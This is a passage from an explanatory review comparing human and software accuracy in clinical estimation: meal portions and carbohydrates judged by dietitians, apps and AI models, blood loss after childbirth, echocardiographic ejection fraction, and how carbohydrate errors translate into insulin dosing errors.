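| Who judged | What they judged from | Bias (kcal) | Limits of agreement (kcal) | Typical error (kcal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | Photographs | −0.2 | −16.1 to +15.7 | 8.1 |
| Dietitians | The same photographs | +3.6 | −11.5 to +18.7 | 8.5 |
| Nurses | The trays | +1.2 | −7.1 to +9.4 | 4.3 |

Tagi and colleagues conclude that the model was more accurate than the dietitians, but this was only because it had less bias. The dietitians' scatter was slightly smaller, about 7.7 kcal against the model's 8.1. The dietitians overestimated by 3.6 kcal on average, and correcting for that would have made them slightly more accurate than the model.

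The nurses' typical error was about half that of either the dietitians or the software. The nurses could see the food from any angle, and perhaps whether a bowl had been touched, which was often unclear in the photographs. They also judged intake every day, while the dietitians did not do so routinely. The study therefore can't separate the effect of seeing the real dish from the effect of practice.

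Patients had finished 230 of the 300 dishes, so answering "all eaten" every time would have been right 77% of the time. Those answers would still have been off by an average of 1.5 steps on the 11-point scale, because the other patients often left a lot. The model did better, with an average error of 0.61 steps. It did poorly on empty bowls, matching the weighed answer for only 47 of the 230 finished dishes, apparently because it mistook food stuck to the sides for leftovers.

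The software also had the menu, and the researchers had trained it on pictures of the same kinds of dish. Tagi and colleagues point out that solid food would be harder to judge, because the software would have to estimate the volume of whatever shape was left.

### Meals described in words

O'Hara and colleagues found that dietitians work from descriptions more often than from photographs, so a test with written meals is closer to their ordinary work, but it doesn't test estimating by eye. If a description gives "two slices of toast with jam", the estimator needs to know what a slice weighs and what it contains. If it gives the weight in grams, the estimator only needs to look up the contents in a food table.

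AJMC's *AI Reshaping Diabetes Care From Nutrition to Clinical Decisions* (2026) describes NutriBench, a tool that estimates carbohydrates from a written description of a meal. Yao Qin, a computer scientist who has type 1 diabetes, built it with colleagues and tested it on more than 15,000 meals from 24 countries. It was faster than human dietitians and at least as accurate, particularly when the dietitians had no nutrition references to consult. This suggests that much of its advantage came from the large amount of food composition data it learned in training, since dietitians without references have to rely on memory.

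Qin's team also simulated how the dietitians' and the software's carbohydrate estimates would affect a patient's blood glucose. This is useful because a 10 g error matters more in a patient who is very sensitive to insulin than in one who isn't, and a percentage score doesn't reflect that difference.

*Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting* (Zagaroli, Caione and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the same written descriptions of 124 meals and snacks. Two paediatric diabetologists and a clinical nutritionist worked out the reference values together from American and Italian food tables. The median reference value was 30.3 g of carbohydrate, and the models' medians were between 29.3 and 30.8 g. Only ChatGPT met the standard the researchers had set in advance, an average within 5% of the clinicians' figure. Gemini and DeepSeek were within 10%.

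This study can show that a model reproduces careful clinical arithmetic, but not whether it is better or worse than clinicians, because any disagreement counts against the model. The same problem arises for *FiberMore*, an app meant to help people with type 2 diabetes eat more fibre. Its trial protocol, *Efficacy of FiberMore, an AI-Based mHealth Intervention to Increase Dietary Fiber Intake*, cites agreement with dietitians' assessments as evidence that the underlying model is accurate, and also says that the model estimates fibre and energy from photographs better than dietitians do. Agreement with dietitians can't show that the model is better than they are, which would have to be tested on meals with known contents.

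Zagaroli and colleagues were right to set a margin and test whether the difference fell within it, which the Bern study did not attempt. A result of "no significant difference" can simply mean that a study was too small to find one.

### People and models on the same cafeteria dishes

Nutrition5k is a collection of about 5,000 weighed cafeteria dishes that engineers often use to test food software. Its creators also had people estimate portions for a small subset of the dishes. Liao and Li quote the average errors from that test as 53% for people with no nutrition training and 41% for trained nutritionists.

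In their own tests on Nutrition5k in July 2026, Liao and Li found errors of 35% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 39% for GPT-5.5, 51% for Claude Fable 5 and 53% for Claude Opus 4.8. Their system, which adds a trained network to Gemini, had an error of 24%. These results don't necessarily mean that three of the five models were slightly more accurate than the nutritionists, or that the trained system was much more accurate.

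The human percentages, however, are averages of each picture's percentage error, whereas Liao and Li divided the average error in grams by the average weight. Suppose an estimator puts a 50 g snack at 100 g and a 450 g dinner at 405 g. The first method gives 55%, the average of 100% and 10%. The second gives 19%, because the average error is 47.5 g and the average weight is 250 g.

Other differences push the opposite way. The models were tested on 100 plates that each held at least two foods, and Liao and Li scored every food separately, so errors on different foods could not cancel out. But they left out the foods a model had missed or misnamed, which made up between 28% and 39% of the food by weight. These figures don't show how the models and the nutritionists would rank if they were scored the same way on the same dishes. The gap between 41% and 24% is large enough that the trained system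 is plausibly better, and a direct comparison would take little work, since the photographs and weights already exist.

### Four calorie apps and no dietitian

Olivia Charles, Aaron Hengist and their colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health ran the test of photo apps described earlier. They used a stricter reference than most of these studies but included no dietitians. Charles presented the results in July 2026 as *Photograph-based AI features in calorie-tracking apps underestimate energy content of meals*. The team took its research-kitchen meals from a study that compared a ketogenic diet with a standard one.

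The apps were MyFitnessPal, LoseIt!, CalAI and Appediet. The shortfalls of 250 to 345 kcal were 27% to 38% of the average meal, which was 918 kcal according to epocrates. Consistency from meal to meal was poor for everything except carbohydrate.

Nutritional Outlook's *Study Finds Popular AI Calorie-Tracking Apps Underestimate Meal Energy* (2026) reports that MyFitnessPal and LoseIt! were more accurate on higher-calorie meals than on lower-calorie ones. Compression alone would predict the opposite. However, the meals ranged only from 592 to 1,211 kcal and differed in fat content as well as size, so an app's errors need not follow meal size.

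These apps underestimated fat by about 30 g per meal, while the three tools in Hiroshima overestimated it. Both errors could arise if the software assumes a typical amount of fat, which would be too much for lean hospital food and too little for a ketogenic dinner. This is only a likely explanation because the tools were different, but the apps' worse results on ketogenic meals fit it.

The study included no dietitians, so it can't show whether a person would have done better with the same photographs. A dietitian can't see melted butter either. She might guess from the look of a meal that it was cooked for a ketogenic diet, or she might underestimate the fat by the same 30 g. The team also didn't correct the portions in the apps, though an attentive user can. Hengist advised people who don't make those corrections to take the results "with a grain of salt."

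*Limited validity of an AI-powered app for dietary assessment* describes another study, in which 20 women with obesity used SNAQ, an app that estimates intake from photographs, to record everything they ate for a week. They also completed 24-hour recalls, in which a person lists everything they ate the previous day. The researchers compared both with the energy the women burned, measured with doubly labelled water. SNAQ's energy estimates were 25% too low and those from the recalls were 50% too low.

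The SNAQ app did better than the women's memories, but its limits of agreement ran from 3,707 kcal a day too low to 2,073 kcal too high. The women burned about 3,000 kcal a day, so the app's estimate for any one woman was nearly useless. As with the dietitians' food diaries, much of the shortfall may be unrelated to portion size.

### Whether software has caught up

The evidence that software has caught up with dietitians comes mainly from photographs of visible food. An app designed before modern language models tied with six specialist dietitians in Bern, and in Tokushima a narrowly trained model did about as well as dietitians on the same pictures. Software has improved a great deal since then, while nothing suggests that dietitians have. Professionals also make large errors. Those in Malaysia who judged photographed lunches were off by an average of 44% to 48% per food, while Li's models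 in late 2026 had average errors of 17% to 25% in the energy people ate, though from tidier photographs of different meals. Where people clearly did better, they had information the software lacked, such as knowledge of the hospital's cooking or a view of the real tray.

Testing dietitians on photographs alone may understate their skill, which includes finding out what they can't see. When O'Hara and colleagues asked seven dietitians what would have improved their estimates, the dietitians wanted to know the fillings, the cooking methods and the type of spread or milk. In a consultation they would ask about these, as they are trained to do, but a photograph-only test measures just the part of the job that software is built for.

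How unfair a photograph-only test is to dietitians depends on their job. Six of those seven dietitians never estimated from photographs, but Vasiloglou and colleagues note that dietitians now often assess people with diabetes remotely from photo diaries. The test is realistic for a dietitian who reviews a week of pictures and has nobody to question about them.

Language models can also ask questions and benefit from the answers. ChatGPT-5's average energy error fell by a quarter when Rodríguez-Jiménez and colleagues told it about the fat, sweetener, dairy and meat in a dish. In O'Hara's study, ChatGPT volunteered many of the same doubts as the dietitians, such as how thickly somebody had spread the butter, and once suggested using a digital scale. None of the comparisons let the dietitians or the software ask anything, so they can't show which would gain more from the answers. A dietitian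 may know better which question matters for a particular patient, but that is an untested guess.

The small number of dietitians is a separate weakness. Testing them on more meals measures their own accuracy more precisely but shows little about the profession. The six in Bern were half of the twelve the researchers had approached, and people who agree to have their estimates checked may be more confident or more skilled than those who decline. An app, by contrast, uses the same estimator for everyone, but the company may have replaced it by the time a study is in print.

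Software probably matches a typical dietitian at estimating the carbohydrate in separate, visible foods when both have only a photograph. The best systems of late 2026 may well be better, though none of these studies compared dietitians with a model released in the second half of that year. The evidence doesn't extend to fat, mixed dishes or meals that the dietitian can ask about.

Researchers could run a better test without new technology. They would need weighed meals from several kitchens, ranging from snacks to very large dinners and including some stews and fried food. They would choose the software before seeing any results and recruit dietitians who estimate portions every week. Both the dietitians and the software could ask the cook a few questions about each meal. Scoring grams of food separately from grams of carbohydrate would show whether an error came from estimating the portion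 or from the food table. The researchers could also score each dietitian individually to show how much accuracy depends on which one a patient sees.

The test should also include a baseline that estimates every meal as the average of the whole set. The Hiroshima researchers could easily have added one, and it would have shown how much of the accuracy on energy came from the hospital's habit of serving 600 kcal meals.

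## Blood loss and heart function: two other clinical estimates

The studies of food found compression, weak effects of experience and a need for a trustworthy reference value. This section examines whether the same is true of estimates of blood loss and heart function. Blood loss matters most after a birth. Doctors have traditionally defined a postpartum haemorrhage as a loss of 500 ml or more within 24 hours, and a severe one as a loss of 1,000 ml or more. Many hospitals still rely on someone to judge by eye whether a woman has reached either threshold.

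### Pools, cloths and mixed fluids

The volume of a pool of blood on a hard floor depends on its depth, which is almost impossible to see because the pool is so thin. A 250 ml pool is about 40 cm across if it is 2 mm deep, but 33 cm across if it is 3 mm deep. Doubling the blood at the same depth widens the pool by only 41%, so someone who goes by width will underestimate large losses. Blood soaks into carpet, clothing and grass, leaving only a stain visible.

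In *Visual estimation of blood loss by UK pre-hospital clinicians*, Townend and Byers (2018) staged eight scenes with measured amounts of artificial blood. They showed photographs and short videos of the scenes to 104 paramedics, doctors and other ambulance and helicopter staff, more than half of whom had over ten years' experience. The table gives the median estimate for each scene.

| Scene | True volume (ml) | Median estimate (ml) |
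|---|---|---|
| Pool on white linoleum | 250 | 200 |
| Pool on light carpet | 250 | 250 |
| Pool on dark, deep-pile carpet | 250 | 150 |
| Nosebleed, tissues in a sink | 32.5 | 50 |
| Self-inflicted wrist injury | 50 | 150 |
| Head injury on tarmac | 200 | 250 |
| Stabbing, tarmac and clothing | 300 | 675 |
| Leg injury, grass and clothing | 1,400 | 500 |

Only four people noticed that the three pools held the same amount. The median estimate for the light carpet was exactly right, but half of the estimates were either below about 112 ml or above 400 ml. No one came within 20% of the true volume on more than five of the eight scenes.

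The leg injury scene had 28 times as much blood as the wrist injury scene, but the median estimate was only 3.3 times as high. This compression was far stronger than with chocolate candies, though the scenes differed in more than volume. Townend and Byers suggest that a stabbing or a self-inflicted wound made people expect more blood, while grass and clothing soaked up much of the blood from the leg. The clinicians also saw each scene once, for 10 or 30 seconds, on a laptop.

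The estimates for the 1,400 ml scene are the most worrying, because 94 of the 104 clinicians put the loss too low and an adult has only about 5 litres of blood. Role, experience and earlier training made no visible difference, although only 15 clinicians had received any training. Townend and Byers recommend leaving visual estimates out of the handover to hospital staff. They expect this to change little for major trauma, where ambulance crews already base their decisions mainly on the type of accident, the injuries and the patient's vital signs.

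Other fluids mixing with the blood cause a different problem. At a vaginal birth, amniotic fluid and urine can end up in the same container as the blood, and *Quantification of blood loss for the diagnosis of postpartum hemorrhage* notes that they can make an estimate too high or too low. During surgery, suction canisters collect rinsing fluid along with blood, so their printed scale shows the combined volume.

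Gerdessen, Neef and colleagues (2021), in *The visually estimated blood volume in scaled canisters*, asked 53 anaesthetists in Frankfurt to estimate how much blood each of four canisters held. The canisters contained expired donor blood diluted with a salt solution. The median estimate was 500 ml, against a true median of 281.5 ml. The median amount of fluid in the canisters, blood and salt solution together, was about 548 ml, so many of the anaesthetists had probably read the scale and subtracted little or nothing for dilution. Trainees and senior physicians did about equally well.

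This explains only part of the error, because the largest overestimate was 1,233 ml and no canister held more than 633 ml of added fluid. The anaesthetists also had less information than they would in an operating theatre, where someone can tell them how much rinsing fluid the team has used.

### Estimates after a real birth

Midwives and other staff also misjudge blood loss at real births, where seeing the bleeding as it happens might make estimating easier than in staged scenes. *Is accurate and reliable blood loss estimation the 'crucial step'* (Hancock, Weeks and Lavender, 2015) reviews 36 studies of how staff and families judge bleeding in childbirth. In one, researchers weighed the blood lost at 150 vaginal births and found that visual estimates were 30% below the weighed amounts in every professional group, regardless of experience.

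Eight other studies used a laboratory method that measures the haemoglobin, the red pigment, washed out of everything the blood has soaked. Seven of them found visual estimates inaccurate, and four reported shortfalls of between 46% and 75%. Underestimation usually grew with the amount of blood lost, while small losses tended to be overestimated. One research team thought that staff were repeating what they had learned about the average loss at a birth. That would be the same bias toward the usual amount that affects portion estimates, but more dangerous, because the unusual cases are the ones that need treatment.

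Staff know that their estimates run low. In a simulated haemorrhage that the review describes, midwives and obstetricians underestimated blood loss by 40% to 49%. When the researchers questioned participants afterwards, 60% said they went by "gut feeling", and 68% said they had deliberately raised their figures to allow for the usual underestimate. The estimates were still too low, perhaps because participants did not know how much to add.

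Hancock and colleagues doubt that most clinicians act on volume. In the interview studies, midwives, birth attendants and families described alarming bleeding by its speed and force and by the woman's condition. Volume estimates often came later, for the record.

### What simulation training changes

Simulated blood is useful for training because the trainer knows exactly how much there is. Al-Kadri, Dahlawi and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of education and clinical assessment on the accuracy of post partum*, trained 123 nurses and physicians at a hospital in Riyadh. They set up ten stations with between 200 and 2,000 ml of imitation blood and clots on pads, on sheets, in basins and on the floor. The imitation material was made partly from grape jelly. Participants had a minute at each station.

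Over the next two months, everyone attended a session with illustrated slides, examples of measured amounts and practice on simulated blood. They then judged the same volumes at ten stations in a different order, without having learned the answers from the first round. The stations held 6,925 ml in total, which the average participant underestimated by 2,399 ml (35%) before training and 514 ml (7%) afterwards. In a final round, participants also got a short case history for each station, and the shortfall dropped to 317 ml.

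The improvement was almost entirely in bias. The table gives the bias and scatter at four of the stations.

| True volume (ml) | Bias before (ml) | Bias after (ml) | Scatter before (ml) | Scatter after (ml) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −80 | +20 | 112 | 98 |
| 700 | −227 | −58 | 259 | 235 |
| 1,050 | −437 | −136 | 505 | 352 |
| 2,000 | −796 | −227 | 730 | 823 |

Averaged over the ten stations, the scatter in estimates was 294 ml before training and 284 ml after. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 95% of trained staff would estimate the 2,000 ml station at between 160 and 3,390 ml. Training improved the group's average estimate, much as seeing one labelled array of dots led people to shift all their estimates at once. But a woman in labour depends on the judgement of the one or two people in the room.

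Before training, experience mattered at only one station. Staff with ten or more years underestimated the 2,000 ml loss by 652 ml, and those with fewer years by 1,032 ml. After training, the two groups were within 20 ml of each other. The original gap is weak evidence that experience helps, since with ten comparisons there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significant by luck. The study also had no untrained control group, so some of the improvement after training may have come from seeing similar stations twice.

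Ponterio, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Multidisciplinary Programed Learning Simulation to Improve Visual Blood Loss Estimation*, also looked for an effect of training on real operations. At a hospital in Staten Island, New York, 88 people, from medical students to surgeons, estimated the volumes at 13 stations holding 30 to 2,000 ml. They then went round again in small groups. Each station now had the correct answer and a familiar object of known volume, such as a 750 ml wine bottle, beside it. A discussion of almost an hour followed.

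In the first round, the average error, ignoring direction, was between 57% and 67% for every profession, including medical students. People with more than ten years' experience were off by 62% on average, the same as those with five or fewer.

The researchers then compared estimates from 179 caesareans in the two months before the training with 193 in the two months after. The average error fell from 47% to 31%. This is the best evidence that training carries over into practice, but the reference value is a weakness. The researchers calculated it from the fall in each woman's haematocrit (the share of her blood made up of red cells), which fluids given during and after surgery also affect. The largest error before training was 625%, and the smallest calculated loss was 110 ml, which together imply an estimate of 800 ml. The largest error after training also works out at an estimate of 800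 ml, for a calculated loss of 283 ml.

Estimates averaged 804 ml before and 819 ml after, so staff seem to write down about 800 ml for an ordinary caesarean. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from fewer implausibly low calculated losses in the second period. A typical caesarean also had only about one trained person present.

### How long the skill lasts

Hancock and colleagues found nine studies that tried to improve visual estimation through teaching or visual guides. None showed a lasting improvement or an effect on clinical practice. Their search ended in 2013, before the Riyadh and Staten Island results appeared, but those results don't change the conclusion because neither study followed up for more than two months.

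The clearest measurement of how this skill fades after training comes from a web-based course whose results Ponterio and colleagues quote. The median estimate was 13.5% too low immediately after the course and 34.6% too low nine months later, which is close to the usual error of untrained staff. Ponterio and colleagues also cite a state-wide programme in Illinois in which the share of staff scoring above 88% on a test rose from 10.9% before training to 49.1% six months later. That result is more encouraging, but it comes from a test rather than from real births.

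Practical skills may last better. *Helping Mothers Survive Bleeding After Birth* followed health workers for nine months after simulation training in managing haemorrhage. Their knowledge had fallen back to where it started, but they had mostly kept their emergency skills, such as compressing the uterus with both hands. The study did not test volume estimates, but it suggests that a hospital with a few hours for training may do better to spend them on the response to bleeding and use a device to measure the volume.

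### Measuring instead of judging

The simplest device for measuring blood loss is a scale. Staff weigh the soaked pads, sheets and gauze, subtract their dry weight, and divide by 1.05, the density of blood in grams per millilitre. *FIGO recommendations on objective measurement of blood loss after birth* (Begum, Nieto-Calvache and colleagues, 2025), written for the international federation of obstetricians, advises each hospital to weigh its own materials dry and post the list of weights where everyone can see it. In practice it treats a gram as a millilitre, which overstates the volume by only 5%.

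They also recommend keeping a running total, and give the example of a woman who loses 400 ml at the birth, passes a clot weighing 150 g two hours later, and at eight hours has a soaked pad holding another 450 g. No single loss reaches 500 ml, but together they come to a litre. Staff judging each loss separately by eye, perhaps on different shifts, could easily miss the total.

In one simulation that Ponterio and colleagues cite, weighing was off by 4% on average and visual estimates by 35%. But weighing takes time and misses blood that stays in the body. *Technology for Quantifying the Postpartum Blood Loss* compared methods in two small groups of women. In the group that bled more, the median was 725 ml by eye and 1,010 ml by weighing. Adding the blood still in the uterus raised the median to 1,240 ml, but the researchers modelled that volume from ultrasound images and could not check it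 directly.

After a vaginal birth, staff can also slide a plastic drape under the woman to funnel blood into a pouch, where marked lines show the total as it rises. Begum and colleagues describe a calibrated drape that can be made from a shopping bag for about five US cents. In some communities, birth attendants use a cloth instead. A Tanzanian *kanga* soaks up roughly 500 ml, so an attendant who sees one fully soaked knows it is time to act.

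In image-based measurement, software uses the colour in a photograph of a sponge or canister to calculate how much haemoglobin is there, then divides by the haemoglobin concentration in the patient's blood. If a canister holds 1,000 ml of fluid with 5 g of haemoglobin per 100 ml, it contains 50 g. A patient whose blood has 12.5 g per 100 ml has therefore lost 400 ml. This calculation corrects for dilution, which the anaesthetists in Frankfurt could not do by eye. An earlier meta-analysis by the Frankfurt group found that colour-based methods were the most accurate, but Ponterio and colleagues describe the wider evidence as conflicting and insufficient. They also report that the choice of method has made no significant difference to transfusion decisions.

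### What the drape did in the E-MOTIVE trial

Accurate measurement of blood loss helps a patient only if somebody acts on it. Hancock and colleagues describe a large European trial in which maternity units in 13 countries either used collection bags or continued to judge blood loss by eye, over 25,381 vaginal births. Severe haemorrhage occurred in 1.71% of births with the bag and 2.06% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. A modest benefit remains possible, but the bag clearly did not greatly improve care.

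E-MOTIVE, a trial in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Tanzania, had a very different result (Gallos, Devall and colleagues, 2023, *Randomized Trial of Early Detection and Treatment of Postpartum Hemorrhage*). It randomly assigned whole hospitals to a new form of care or to usual care. Including its baseline phase, the study covered 210,132 women in 78 hospitals. Under the new care, staff used a calibrated drape and, as soon as they found a haemorrhage, gave a set of treatments together: massage of the uterus, drugs to make it contract, tranexamic acid to help the blood clot, intravenous fluids, and an examination to find the source. Hospitals also got training, regular feedback on their results, a stocked emergency trolley and local staff who championed the change.

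According to Contemporary OB/GYN (2023), a trade magazine, severe haemorrhage occurred in 1.6% of women in the E-MOTIVE hospitals and 4.3% in the others. Transfusions were also less common, at 1.2% compared with 1.9%. There were 17 maternal deaths in the E-MOTIVE hospitals and 28 in the others, too few to judge an effect on deaths alone.

The trial tested the whole package, and Begum and colleagues say it is impossible to separate the drape's effect from that of the other parts, although they think early detection was very likely a key factor. The figures they quote allow a rough calculation. Staff detected 93.1% of haemorrhages in the E-MOTIVE hospitals and 51.1% in the others. Among women with a haemorrhage, 91.2% received the full set of treatments in the E-MOTIVE hospitals and 19.4% in the others.

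Under usual care, then, at most about 38 of every 100 detected haemorrhages led to the full set of treatments, compared with 98 of every 100 under E-MOTIVE. If the usual-care hospitals had matched E-MOTIVE's detection rate but treated the same share of detected cases as before, the proportion of women getting the full set would have risen from 19% to about 35%. If they had matched only its treatment rate for detected cases, the proportion would have reached about 50%. Both figures are well below the 91% under E-MOTIVE. The calculation is crude, because women under usual care may have received some of the treatments without the full set, and the 93% detection rate under E-MOTIVE depended on training as well as on the drape.

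The usual-care hospitals also used a drape so that researchers could measure the blood, but it had no marks. Mammoliti, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *When are postpartum haemorrhages diagnosed*, report that staff there judged the volume by eye. The comparison was therefore between a marked drape with the rest of the package and an unmarked drape. Even with most of the blood collected in one place, staff using the unmarked drape missed about half of the haemorrhages.

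Part of the gain in speed came from the rule that staff applied to the drape reading. In a study by Mammoliti and colleagues, observers watched 2,578 births in the E-MOTIVE hospitals, where staff diagnosed 295 haemorrhages. Hospitals in Kenya, Nigeria and Tanzania had agreed to act at 300 ml if the woman also had an abnormal sign, such as a fast pulse or a soft uterus, and at 500 ml regardless. South African hospitals used only the 500 ml threshold. All four countries used the same kind of drape, and the median time from birth to diagnosis was 15 to 17 minutes in the first three and 30 minutes in South Africa. The countries differ in other ways, but blood loss reaches 300 ml before it reaches 500 ml.

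In October 2025 the World Health Organization and the international federations of obstetricians and midwives adopted a similar rule. WHO's *Consolidated guidelines for the prevention, diagnosis and treatment of postpartum haemorrhage* (2025) recommend measuring blood loss objectively at every birth and starting treatment at 300 ml if the woman's pulse or blood pressure is abnormal, or at 500 ml even if both are normal. The evidence for the 300 ml rule came from records of more than 300,000 women in 23 countries. The rule means treating some women who would have been fine without treatment, which the guidelines justify on the grounds that the treatments are safe and a missed haemorrhage can kill. The guidelines also warn that detecting a haemorrhage is unlikely to help unless it is treated promptly.

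The two bodies disagree a little about equipment. Begum and colleagues list reusable trays with volume marks as a reasonable, cheaper choice, while WHO says current evidence does not support the accuracy of trays and jars. WHO's caution seems right for a device whose readings are meant to trigger treatment, at least until someone has tested the trays against weighed blood.

### Judging a heartbeat by eye

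Cardiologists face a problem that a drape or a scale can't solve, because the quantity they need is inside a moving heart. The left ventricle is the chamber that pumps blood to the body, and its **ejection fraction** is the share of its blood that it pumps out with each beat:

ejection fraction = (volume when full − volume after the squeeze) ÷ volume when full

If a ventricle holds 120 ml when full and 50 ml after it contracts, it has ejected 70 ml, or 58%, which is normal. Doctors usually describe 40% or less as reduced. Ejecting 35% or less is one of the standard criteria for implanting a defibrillator, a device that shocks the heart out of a dangerous rhythm, so a difference of a few percentage points can change a patient's treatment.

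The usual test is an echocardiogram, an ultrasound video of the heart. A technician called a sonographer records it, and a cardiologist signs the final report. An experienced reader can watch a few beats, see how far the walls move inward and how much they thicken, and say "about 45%". In the slower, formal method, the reader traces the inner edge of the ventricle on the frames where it is fullest and emptiest, in two views at right angles. Software then divides the ventricle into a stack of thin discs and adds up their volumes.

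Ejection fraction has an advantage over grams of rice or millilitres of blood because it is a proportion. If the ultrasound scale made every length 10% too long, both volumes would come out 33% too high, and the ratio between them would not change. People judging dots and hospital staff judging how much of a tray was gone also did much better with proportions than with amounts.

Errors that affect the two volumes differently don't cancel. The edge of the ventricle is often blurred, and a slightly wrong angle can cut off its tip. If a reader traces the full ventricle 10% too small, at 108 ml, and the empty one 10% too large, at 55 ml, the calculated ejection fraction is 49% instead of the true 58%.

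Readers can learn to agree more closely. In *Can a Teaching Intervention Reduce Interobserver Variability in LVEF Assessment* (2011), Johri, Picard and colleagues had cardiologists estimate ejection fraction from a set of videos, showed them how their answers compared with reference values, and tested them again later. The spread between readers narrowed from about 14 percentage points to about 8. The same kind of practice helps people estimate portions, but there the trainer can get the right answer by weighing the food. Reference values for heart videos have to come from other readers or another kind of scan.

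### AI against sonographers, with the cardiologist blinded

Software can learn to read these videos from large archives in which every exam already has a recorded ejection fraction. *Video-based AI for beat-to-beat assessment of cardiac function* (Ouyang, He and colleagues, 2020) describes EchoNet-Dynamic, a program trained this way on about 10,000 videos from Stanford University's hospital. The program's estimates differed from the recorded values by an average of 4.1 percentage points on Stanford videos and 6.0 on videos from another hospital.

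Some of the same researchers then ran a randomised trial, *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023). In most hospitals, a sonographer makes the first measurement and a cardiologist reviews and corrects it. From 3,769 exams at Cedars-Sinai hospital in Los Angeles, the researchers excluded 274 with poor images. They randomly assigned about half of the other 3,495 to a first measurement by AI and the rest to one of 25 sonographers. A cardiologist then saw the traced video and the measurement, without knowing whether they came from AI or a sonographer, and gave a final figure.

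The main outcome was how often the cardiologist changed the first reading by more than 5 percentage points. That happened in 16.8% of the exams read by AI and 27.2% of those read by sonographers. The trial was designed to show only that AI was no worse, but the results showed it was better on this measure. The blinding worked well. When asked to guess who had made the first reading, the cardiologists were right 32% of the time, wrong 24% of the time and unsure the rest of the time.

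A cardiologist who sees a first reading of "55%" on the screen will tend to stay near it, which can make that reading look more accurate than it is. Because the cardiologists did not know whether a reading came from the AI or a sonographer, this effect should have been equally strong in both groups, so it can't easily explain why they corrected the sonographers more often. It does mean that the 16.8% is an underestimate of how often cardiologists would have disagreed with the AI if they had not seen its reading first.

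The researchers could partly answer this, because each exam already had an ejection fraction from a cardiologist who had read it earlier in ordinary care. The final figures differed from the earlier ones by an average of 6.3 points in the AI group and 7.2 points in the sonographer group, so the AI group was again closer, by about one point. The size of both differences is more striking, because it shows how far apart two cardiologists' readings of the same heartbeat usually are.

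Studies since then have looked mostly at speed and wider use. In the AI-Echo trial at Juntendo University in Tokyo, published in 2025, sonographers used automatic measurement software on some days and not on others, in random order. With the software, an exam took 13.0 minutes on average instead of 14.3, and the team completed 16.7 exams a day instead of 14.1. The trial measured workload, so it adds little on accuracy. *Complete AI-Enabled Echocardiography Interpretation With Multitask Deep Learning* (Holste, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2025) tested PanEcho, a program that reports 39 findings and measurements from a single exam. Its ejection fraction estimates were off by an average of 4.2 points at the hospitals where it was developed and 4.5 points elsewhere.

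### When the reference value is another reading

The reference value limits how far engineers can reduce the measured error of 4.2 points. Suppose two cardiologists' readings scatter equally and independently around the true value, and differ from each other by 6.3 to 7.2 points on average. Dividing by √2 gives each cardiologist's average error, 4.5 to 5.1 points. A program that was always exactly right would therefore still appear to be off by that much when scored against one cardiologist.

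PanEcho's error is already in that range, though its reference readings came from other hospitals and may have been more consistent. An error score can't show whether such a program is close to the truth or has learned the habits of the people who labelled its training videos. If a hospital's cardiologists all read 3 points too high, a program trained on their readings will probably do the same, and it will look accurate in every comparison with them. The same problem arose when researchers scored language models' carbohydrate estimates against the clinicians' own figures.

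Averaging a panel's readings lets a study detect smaller errors in the software, but it doesn't remove any bias the readers share. Magnetic resonance imaging gives sharper pictures and more repeatable volumes, and many researchers treat it as the best available reference, but a person or program still has to trace the edge of the ventricle. Researchers can also test whether the experts' or the software's readings better predict which patients later develop heart failure, but this takes years of follow-up, and heart failure depends on much besides the ejection fraction.

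Estimates of blood loss after a birth are far easier to check than estimates of ejection fraction, because the blood can be weighed. A midwife's estimate, a trainee's and a camera's can all be compared with the reading on the same kitchen-type scale, which settles any disagreement regardless of who is the expert. The scale is also cheap enough to use at the bedside, so a hospital can stop asking people to judge the volume at all. When software and a cardiologist differ by 6 points on ejection fraction, it is unclear which one is wrong, and the patient's treatment may depend on the answer.

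## Using estimates in care: safe error and work shared between people and software

A small error in ejection fraction matters mainly for patients near the cut-off for a defibrillator. Carbohydrate estimates have no such cut-off. People with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin, use each estimate to set their insulin dose, so every gram of error changes the dose.

### From a wrong estimate to a wrong dose

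The usual rule for a meal is:

dose = carbohydrate ÷ ratio

The insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and it varies from person to person. Someone whose ratio is 10 g per unit needs 6 units for a 60 g meal. If she estimates the meal at 75 g, she takes 7.5 units, 1.5 too many.

The effect of the extra insulin depends on how far each unit lowers her blood glucose:

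change in glucose = (carbohydrate error ÷ ratio) × fall per unit

Suppose each unit of insulin lowers her blood glucose by 2.5 millimoles per litre (mmol/l). The usual target range is 3.9 to 10 mmol/l. If the correct dose would have brought her to 7, the overdose takes her to about 3.3, which is hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose). This can cause shaking and confusion, and severe episodes can cause unconsciousness. Underestimating the meal by 15 g would leave her at about 10.8, slightly above the range, and she could take more insulin later. An overestimate is therefore the more urgent danger.

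Researchers have tested how much error people can tolerate by deliberately giving them the wrong insulin dose. Smart, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Children and adolescents on intensive insulin therapy maintain postprandial glycaemic control*, gave 31 young people lunches with 50, 60 and 70 g of carbohydrate on three consecutive days, always with the insulin dose for 60 g. Glucose monitors showed no difference between the lunches for two and a half hours. After that, glucose was up to 1.9 mmol/l higher after the 70 g lunch but stayed within international targets.

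Errors of 20 g in estimating carbohydrate did disrupt blood glucose control. In a later experiment, 34 young people took the insulin dose for 60 g of carbohydrate with breakfasts that contained between 40 and 80 g. After the 40 g breakfast, they had a one in three chance of hypoglycaemia between two and three hours after eating. After the 80 g breakfast, their blood glucose was more likely to reach 12 mmol/l or above. The researchers concluded that estimates should be within 10 g of the true amount.

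According to *Modeling Carbohydrate Counting Error in Type 1 Diabetes Management*, the common practice of accepting a 10 g error for any meal or snack comes from an experiment by Smart and colleagues, who tested only 60 g doses. Extending it to other meals seems reasonable, because under the formula a 10 g error has the same effect on a snack as on a dinner. It is riskier to use the same limit for every patient, because the largest safe error varies. *In Silico Validation of Personalized Safe Intervals for Carbohydrate Counting Errors* calculates that error for each simulated patient from the patient's ratio and response to insulin. The average for 33 patients was 9.1 g, but the limit was 5.5 g for one adolescent and 16.6 g for another.

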